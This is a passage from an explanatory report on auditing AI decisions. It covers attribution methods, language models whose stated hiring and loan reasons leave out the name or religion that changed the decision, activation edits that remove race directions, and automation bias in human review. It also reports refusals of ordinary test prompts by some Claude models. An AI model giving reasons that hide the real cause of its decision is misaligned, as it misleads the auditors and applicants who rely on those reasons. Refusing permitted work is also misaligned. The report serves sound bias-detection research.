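The zero is correct about the model's formula, since someone from group A with the same postcode would also be refused. But an auditor who read it as a sign of fairness would miss that the model approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The −0.15 gives some indication of that gap, but a developer could wrongly conclude from it that deleting the group from the inputs would help.

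According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions agree only when inputs are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice between them depends on the purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that giving credit to an input the model doesn't use can help expose redlining, in which lenders avoid certain neighbourhoods. An auditor at least needs to know which version the software computes.

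Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a network on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, gave race an average importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet the network predicted high incomes for one racial group at only 56% of the rate for another. The researchers suggest that proxies carried the effect of race. That is plausible, but actual incomes may also have differed by race, in which case even a perfect model would show a gap. Their tool also splits every attribute into two groups, which is crude for race.

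Correlated inputs can also swap places in an importance ranking when a developer retrains a model. If income and postcode carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on postcode. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A faithful and complete ranking has to put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, so it can't be stable. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

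A lender's audit might therefore flag postcode as a proxy in one model but not in a retrained copy. Caraker and colleagues call such an audit a coin flip, but that description is fair only if the two correlated inputs matter about equally. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.7, the inputs' importance ranking stopped flipping once their effects differed by 0.2. With a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference, one of their experiments found no flips and another found flips 48% of the time. An explanation can also be right about the current model even if it would be wrong about the next version.

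The proposed remedy is to average the explanations of at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order is uncertain. This makes the ranking stable, but an applicant who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the specific model used in that decision, and the average may not describe it accurately.

### Methods that disagree

Two methods can also give different explanations of the same model output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. The cause can be a setting that users barely notice. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation gave watermarked areas more importance than unmarked ones, and another variant gave them less.

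*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that when explanation methods disagree, users have little evidence for choosing between them, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. But methods that agree can all be misleading. With the normal colour encoding, all five methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted a watermark that was useless to the balanced networks. Hinns and Martens found that six saliency methods largely agreed about photographs of Chihuahuas, but they warn that some of this agreement came from their own procedure, which ranked last any part that the software had failed to outline.

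### How far do the usual safeguards help?

Defenders of these tools reply that a good audit doesn't depend on one map. Delzer and Bender note that audits based on explanations have repeatedly found unexpected faults in accurate models.

Pooling attributions from many images reduces noise and can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, as it did with the padding around pictures of aeroplanes. It doesn't correct the maps' tendency to highlight conspicuous features, because they all share it. Comparing the model with one trained on balanced data may correct this, since a conspicuous feature should stand out in both models' maps. OSCAR makes this comparison, and it detected the diffuse signs of sex in chest X-rays. But the auditor has to name the attribute in advance, and Achara and colleagues assume that images line up well enough for a region to show the same thing in each one.

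A second safeguard is to test the explainer itself on a planted shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to some training pictures of dogs, then to pictures of ships, to see whether the model called the ships dogs and whether the explanations highlighted the patch. When explanation methods disagree, a developer can use such tests to discard methods that fail. But a coloured patch is conspicuous, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous will pass. A fair test also needs a control model, trained on pictures in which the patch did not help predict the label, and the method should give the patch much less importance in that model. Even then, success with a patch is little evidence that the method would find signs of race in an X-ray.

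The third safeguard, a counterfactual test, is the most direct. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, explain why attribution is a poor substitute. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to everyone over 60 and 0 to everyone else. Attribution gives age much of the credit for a 70-year-old's score, yet changing the age to 71 would not change the score. They prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting whether a small change in an input would alter the output. On eight standard datasets, both methods performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. They recommend changing the input many times and recording the model's output each time.

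Editing the input and checking whether the output changes can show whether a model relies on conspicuous but irrelevant features, and it can settle many disagreements between explanation methods. It works less well for proxies. In the lending example, changing the applicant's group has no effect, so the auditor has to think of changing the postcode and then check where each group lives. Diffuse signals are harder still to test, because nobody knows how to edit an X-ray to change only the signs of the patient's race. Hinns and Martens also note that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large modern models.

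### What a clean explanation is worth

As an invented example, suppose 30% of models like the one under audit have a certain bias, and an explanation method flags 60% of the biased models and 40% of the others. Out of 100 models, it leaves 12 biased and 42 unbiased ones unflagged, so a clean result lowers the chance of bias only from 30% to 22%. A flag raises it to 39%. A method that highlights a tag almost equally whether or not the model uses it would do no better. A developer can also deliberately build a biased model whose explanations show no sign of the bias.

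An explanation that shows no sign of bias is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, and it shouldn't outweigh a measured gap in error rates between groups. If an explanation highlights a suspicious feature, the auditor can test whether the model relies on it by changing that feature in many inputs. If the outputs hardly change, the explanation probably pointed to the wrong cause, and the auditor still has to find the cause of any gap in error rates that prompted the audit.

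## Can a language model's stated reasons be used to detect its bias?

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to check than a saliency map. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants could ask for a reason with every decision, then search the reasons for mentions of race or sex. Researchers have proposed the same kind of monitoring for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Both methods work only if the text mentions the factors that affected the decision.

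### The same CV with a different name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real CVs from the IT industry. They varied the name and pronouns on each CV to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and left the qualifications unchanged. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

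When the prompts described the job only briefly, the models looked fair, with gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, widened the gap between Black and White candidates from 2 points to 11 for Mistral Small 24B. The gap reached 6 to 9 points for the three commercial models when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap, averaged across the four instructions, was 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

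Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the measurable race gap. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

The researchers searched the written justifications for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined longer reasoning from Claude 4 Sonnet, in a test where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the name and pronouns did, and the reasoning never mentioned either as a factor.

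One of these CVs belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of government and military experience. The model accepted the candidate under the name Tamika Williams, describing the skills as transferable. It rejected the same candidate under the name Todd Baker, citing the military background and an outdated CV format. Both explanations listed the background and format as concerns, so a recruiter who read only one would have found nothing suspicious.

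Real hiring might produce different gaps. The prompts contained little about the job's requirements, a criticism that Karvonen called fair in the discussion of his post *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*. A vague job description probably leaves more candidates on the borderline, where a small preference can change the decision. The reason for the direction of the bias is also unclear. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description of its culture left the gaps about the same size.

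Newer models may have smaller gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released up to April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex, while most of the other models released since 2024 favoured Black and female names, usually by about 2 points or less. But the models had to answer in one word, with any reasoning switched off, so the study can't show whether newer models state their reasons more fully. Its prompts also named the employer without describing the company's culture, and K&M found their larger gaps only after adding such details.

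### Why the reasons can leave out the cause

A language model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they are not a record of the calculations behind its decision. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training for reasoning models gives them an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

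A model's stated reasons for a hiring decision can easily omit the deciding factor, because most CVs contain facts that could support either answer. Suppose a model accepts candidates who score above 50, and it gives one candidate 48 points for qualifications and 4 for the name. Its stated reasons list the degree and experience that earned the 48 points. These reasons are true, but the model would have rejected the candidate without the points for the name. Written reasoning may be more reliable for a long calculation, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer.

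*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it. In later tests, some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint but still gave the answer it suggested. According to Karvonen's post, studies of this kind often find that only 20–40% of the reasoning is faithful.

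Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found a similar problem with ordinary questions. When researchers separately asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Someone who saw only one answer could not tell that the model tended to say yes to both questions.

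### Searching for unstated biases

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for attributes to test, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which ones matter. A language model reads 30 examples of a task and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many inputs, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test makes a decision on each version.

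Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. If 60 pairs change in favour of the attribute and 20 change against it, the attribute probably matters, whereas 40 changes each way give no sign of a consistent preference. The method reports a bias when the imbalance is too large to put down to chance, after allowing for the number of attributes tested. It classes the bias as unstated if the reasons cite the attribute in no more than 30% of the changed pairs, so an "unstated" bias may still be mentioned occasionally.

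The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Every unstated gender bias they found favoured women, and every unstated racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. In hiring, the effects were mostly 3 to 5 points. They also found preferences that a standard demographic audit would miss. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that didn't ask for Spanish.

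Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion instead of a majority one. Its stated reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the stated reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and an acceptable risk in the other.

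Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by instructing a model to apply particular biases. They told it to hide the bias from its reasoning in 40 tests and to state it in another 40. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It may find a smaller share of natural biases, since instructed biases could be unusually strong. It also can't find a bias that the suggesting model never proposes. Some of the weaker findings are uncertain, since a third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

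Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics much more openly than the other models. Its reasoning mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The method drops attributes that the reasons mention often, so it doesn't check whether the background affected the decision anyway.

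### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can look for race there instead. Each layer of a language model turns every small piece of text, called a token, into a long list of numbers known as activations. Such a list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space often corresponds to a concept. Karvonen and Marks looked for directions that separate people by race and by gender in four models with public weights. For race, the procedure in each layer is:

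1. Run the model on descriptions of people from two racial groups and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, σ, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a CV, move each activation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged.

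In symbols, where v·u is the position of v along the direction:

u = [(r₊ − r₋) / σ], scaled to length 1

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Suppose the group averages are at positions 4 and 2, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 2.2 moves up by 0.8. Both end at 3, so this direction no longer distinguishes them in the rest of the calculation. The researchers made the same correction for gender.

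The averages came from artificial decision scenarios, not from the CVs, so the experiment also tested whether the directions carried over to new data. They did, and the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The table shows how much the edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how it changed the share of candidates accepted when the prompts included realistic details.

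| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability fell only slightly after the edit, except in Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points. That model's acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. This rise seems too large to come mainly from correcting bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Even if the model had started with gaps of 12 points by race and 12 by gender, raising every group to the level of the most favoured one would have increased the average acceptance rate by only 12 points. The edit probably changed something else about how the model judged CVs.

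If the gap closes when an edit to the activations stops the model from using the direction, information along that direction was helping to produce the gap. The developer can then leave the edit in place, which keeps the gap closed for similar inputs.

The race edit also helped explain a bias that didn't depend on names. The researchers removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had built it without any information about colleges. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college, rather than responding only to differences in prestige or academic focus.

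The method assumes that a single direction captures most of what the model encodes about race, and that the two sets of descriptions differ in little else. If the direction also carries relevant information, the edit removes that too. The researchers tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, so other groups would need their own directions and tests. An employer that rents a model through an online service usually can't see its activations. Karvonen also acknowledged that he had not compared the edit with further training, which might reduce the bias too.

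### Measuring how long a model reasons

The length of a chain of thought may contain information that its words leave out. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) argues that a model's final output can't show which associations lie behind it. He and Messi Lee adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. People tend to respond faster when the pairings match a common stereotype.

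In their 2025 preprint *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Lee and Lai describe telling models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round. They gave the models one name at a time and counted the tokens in the reasoning. A model that followed both instructions perfectly would look unbiased from its answers, but it might need more reasoning for one instruction than for the other.

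OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the common association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more in most of the ten tests, though the effects were smaller for DeepSeek-R1. The method works even when developers hide the reasoning text, as OpenAI did for o3-mini, as long as they report the number of tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in the tests on race and gender, with longer reasoning for the stereotyped pairings. It also refused 21% of the prompts, mostly ones that called for a stereotyped pairing. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause. The model's reasoning often described the task as a test of bias, but Lee and Lai found that this didn't explain the differences in length.

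Token counts are only indirect evidence of social bias. All five models also reasoned for longer when they had to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so the measure responds to unusual pairings in general. The study didn't test whether a model with a larger difference in token counts makes less fair decisions. The meaning of the human test is also disputed. *New study challenges the core assumption…* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 109,000 sessions suggesting that people's scores depend more on a deliberate effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

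There is better evidence that stereotyped associations can affect decisions. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. Chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning can reduce some such associations. An auditor should therefore test a model with reasoning on or off, depending on which its users will choose.

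### When stated reasons are useful

Sometimes a model's stated reasons reveal its bias directly. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 medical conditions. Compared with published US figures, DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Black patients by a median of 31 percentage points. The researchers read a sample of 20 of its chains of thought and found that it chose patients' demographics by citing links between groups and diseases, such as a condition being "more prevalent in" one group, without using any figures.

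DeepSeek-R1 may have discussed race and sex so openly in its reasoning because it had to assign both to each patient. The hiring models, by contrast, had explicit instructions not to let race or sex influence the decision. Stated reasons may therefore be least informative where the law or the developer forbids using an attribute, which is also where an auditor most needs to detect that use.

Comparing many explanations can reveal a pattern that no single one shows. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) found that language models' hiring rationales used warmer words for women and more "agentic" words, which suggest drive and strength, for men with matching CVs. Differences by race were inconsistent. The gender pattern also depended partly on the word "strong", which made up about 65% of the agentic adjectives in one set of CVs. Without it, GPT-3.5's rationales were slightly more agentic for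 women.

Bias in the reasoning is also an imperfect guide to bias in the answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6. Even a correlation of 0.6 would leave 64% of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Still, most of the correlations were statistically significant, so when the reasoning is biased, the answers are worth investigating.

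*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is reasonable if the text accurately describes the other influences, since no short explanation can list everything. But an auditor looking for bias needs to find the omitted influence, and to do that they have to change a detail, such as a person's name, and compare the model's decisions.

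## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

An explanation helps catch a wrong output only if the person reading it notices the fault and acts on it. Hospitals, employers and police forces that use imperfect models often leave the final decision to a trained person, relying on that person to notice errors. In experiments, however, people have often accepted wrong outputs, and explanations have made little difference.

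### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers observed this bias in aviation and similar work with systems that did not use AI. People overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its advice when the advice was wrong. They may miss the signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own.

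If a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, a doctor who can't tell which outputs are wrong does best by accepting them all. But the 95% may have been measured at another hospital, or it may be an average, with much worse results for some patients.

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow. This can exaggerate the effect of the advice, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where someone had the right answer and gave it up for the system's wrong one. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 patients. A doctor working alone gets 80 of them right, but after seeing the model's outputs she gets only 50 right, because she switches from the correct answer to the model's wrong one for 30 patients. The usual measure would count up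 to 50 of her answers as overreliance, while the stricter one would count 30.

People can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong than when it is right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of correct suggestions, so they overstate the harm from wrong ones.

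This may be partly because people defer to advice in general. In another experiment described there, Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known test of whether explanations help, a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

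Each clinician saw two cases without a model, then six with one. Three of the six used an ordinary model, and three used a model whose predictions the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that figure in percentage points.

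| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss caused by the biased model (2.3 of 11.3 points). The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it.

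The figures also suggest that, without explanations, the loss from biased predictions would cancel out the gain from ordinary ones if roughly 20% of predictions were biased. With explanations, the threshold is roughly 33%. A model biased only against patients over 65 could easily exceed either level in a hospital with many older patients, even if it had been helpful overall where it was developed.

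According to Jabbour, the explanations failed because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. With a heatmap over an X-ray, the clinician has to decide whether the model should have used the highlighted area, and the heatmap may not accurately show what the model used.

### Explanations that people like

Other experiments with image explanations have found similarly small benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons always did the three readings in that order, the first increase may also partly reflect seeing the scans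 a second time.

The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of feature attribution. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change for the model's output to change. This result is encouraging if the model is right, but greater trust could make people less likely to catch its mistakes. Ratings of trust and satisfaction are therefore poor evidence that an explanation makes a decision safer.

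*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

An explanation that makes people agree with a model more often can raise their accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and doctors accept 70% of its diagnoses, regardless of whether they are correct. They accept 56 correct diagnoses and 14 wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 80%, they accept 64 correct diagnoses and 16 wrong ones. Their average accuracy will probably improve, but two more patients receive the model's wrong diagnosis.

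Some of the favourable evidence doesn't test whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explained advice helped people screen patients remotely for a throat infection. But all of the advice in the study was correct, so even someone who accepted it without reading the explanation would have done well.

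### Doctors working with language models

If doctors could reliably tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones, a doctor with a model should do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* reviews three relevant randomized trials. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, a year later, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

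In the third trial, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, some doctors received the AI's opinion first and others received it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

These trials measured overall performance, so they don't show how often doctors accepted wrong answers. They suggest that any mistakes the doctors caught were roughly offset by good answers they rejected or failed to use. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes on familiar cases, so doctors have less to correct and may get less practice at spotting the mistakes that remain.

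### Recruiters with biased recommendations

The previous section described language models that favoured some candidates by race without mentioning race in their reasons. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people make the final choice. They asked 528 people to pick candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers simulated recommendations from language models with different degrees of racial bias.

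According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were similarly biased. When the bias was severe, HR Dive reports, they still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time, so their decisions were only slightly less biased than the AI's. Participants' existing preferences probably don't explain these results, since they chose both groups at equal rates without AI.

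Taking an implicit association test first reduced the bias in participants' choices by 13%, possibly because it made them think about their own biases. These choices did not affect real applicants, and professional recruiters might choose more carefully.

Even a careful recruiter may not detect this kind of bias after seeing only a few decisions. Suppose a tool recommends the White candidate in 70% of choices between a White and a Black candidate with equal qualifications. In ten such choices, it would typically recommend the White candidate seven times. A fair tool would recommend the White candidate seven or more times in 17% of such sets of ten, so the recruiter has little reason to be suspicious. An employer that found the tool had recommended the White candidate in 140 of 200 choices could practically rule out chance. Reading an explanation for each of the ten decisions would not help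 the recruiter if, as in the CV experiments, the explanations cited only real qualifications and shortcomings.

### Police face searches

When tests revealed bias in the British police's face-recognition algorithm, the authorities pointed to human review. According to the Home Office, a specially trained operator first compares the images the search returns. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it along with the other evidence. In 2025, the Home Office reported that the police were confident these practices protected the public from the bias.

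The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings on these practices in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian's coverage, quotes the main ones. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", a lead they had to check before acting against anyone. Some "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

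Some users also searched with blurred images or ones showing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. In those cases, the users caused the distribution shift by giving the algorithm inputs unlike the good photographs it handles best.

Even a small proportion of careless checks could affect many people. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-recognition software, gives the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. About 74% of them, or roughly 215,000, returned at least one possible match. Nobody has published how many of those led police to the wrong person. In *Facial recognition technology* (March 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary how many people the police had arrested after a mistaken identification and how the Home Office kept track of them.

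One of those people was Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that police handcuffed him at his home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage, who looked "10 years younger".

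The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026 and calls such errors "as much human as machine". McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

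Comparing the two faces again is a weak way to catch a wrong facial recognition match. The software picks out the people who most resemble the suspect, so even a wrong match will usually look fairly convincing to an officer. Phone records or an alibi are better checks because they don't depend on resemblance.

### When people do catch mistakes

People don't always accept a wrong output. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without a model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 observations (0.2% of the total), a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and made a worse diagnosis as a result. Diagnoses improved with the model more often than they got worse.

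The model still misled pathologists in 12 of the 120 cases where it was wrong, or 10%. The share of correct judgements it overturned may be higher, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong anyway. The total harm was small mainly because the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time. If it were wrong 20% of the time at another hospital and misled pathologists just as often when it was wrong, it would mislead them in 2% of observations instead of 0.2%.

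One argument is that people catch some mistakes and not others because they weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to make a diagnosis from scratch. If the explanation cites a blood test that settles the question, she can look up the result in one minute, and she probably will. If the explanation is a heatmap, she has to interpret the X-ray herself to judge it, which takes most of the ten minutes, so if she is busy she may accept the output without checking. On this view, explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them takes less effort than redoing the task.

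This argument fits the weak effect of image explanations in Jabbour's study, but the study can't confirm it because it did not vary the effort needed to check. The argument is also limited because an easy check may test the wrong thing. A recruiter can confirm within seconds that a rejected candidate's CV has an outdated format, the reason given in the model's explanation. To find out whether the model would have accepted the same CV under another name, the recruiter has to change the name on a copy and run the model again.

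Another approach is to delay the model's output until people have recorded their own answer, so that they do the work themselves and can easily see any disagreement. They may still change their minds, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a 2005 study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to revise their diagnosis when a computer system disagreed. This can correct a mistake or introduce one, and a delay alone doesn't help them judge which answer to keep. But with both answers on record, a hospital can later work out how often its doctors abandoned a correct one.

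### What human review does to a gap between groups

Even reviewers who catch many mistakes may not make a biased system fairer. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of people in group A and 20% in group B, and reviewers correct 30% of the errors in each group without introducing new ones. The error rates fall to 3.5% and 14%, but errors are still four times as common in group B.

Reviewers reduce that ratio only if they catch a larger share of the errors about group B than of those about group A. They are more likely to do this if they have relevant information that the model lacks, such as a patient's account of symptoms that a camera records badly on dark skin. If they know less about group B than about group A, or share the assumptions behind the model's labels, they may catch a smaller share and increase the ratio.

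## What should be checked before relying on a model's output?

Human reviewers catch only some of a model's mistakes, so before an organisation relies on the outputs, it should find out how often the model is wrong on the organisation's own cases, and for which people. It can't learn this from the developer's test score. Most of the checks need a sample of local cases with correct answers, and collecting those answers is often the main expense.

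### Testing on local cases

External validation tests a finished model on data from a time, place, population or device not represented in its development data. The table gives an example of each for a model that reads scans.

| What differs | Test cases | A problem the test could reveal | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Next year's patients at the same hospital | New diagnostic criteria | Dependence on that hospital's scanner |
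| Place | Patients at another hospital | Dependence on local habits, such as tags on images | Changes that happen later at both hospitals |
| Device | Similar patients on another make of scanner | Sensitivity to resolution or contrast | A different mix of illnesses |
| Population | Patients of an age or background that was rare in training | Poor accuracy for that group | Poor accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner |

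A model can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. A model that depends on how one make of scanner renders an image will still do well on next year's patients, because the hospital has the same machine. A test at another hospital usually changes the place, the device and the population together, so although good results are encouraging, bad results don't show which change was responsible. A hospital about to replace its scanner can test how the new machine affects the model by running it on images of the same patients from both scanners.

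Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026), in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, describe models that score around 99% on a public collection of retinal scans but were not tested on any others. They judge that using such models across different devices is still at the research stage. The camera matters because the earliest sign of diabetic eye disease is a few tiny, faint spots on the retina, which a lower-contrast camera could easily miss.

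The test should also use the cut-off that the clinic will use. IDx-DR and EyeArt, early products that screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, use a fixed cut-off to determine whether to refer a patient. Oladele and colleagues point out that much of the research reports accuracy across several grades of severity without choosing a cut-off. A clinic can't tell from those results how many ill patients the model would miss.

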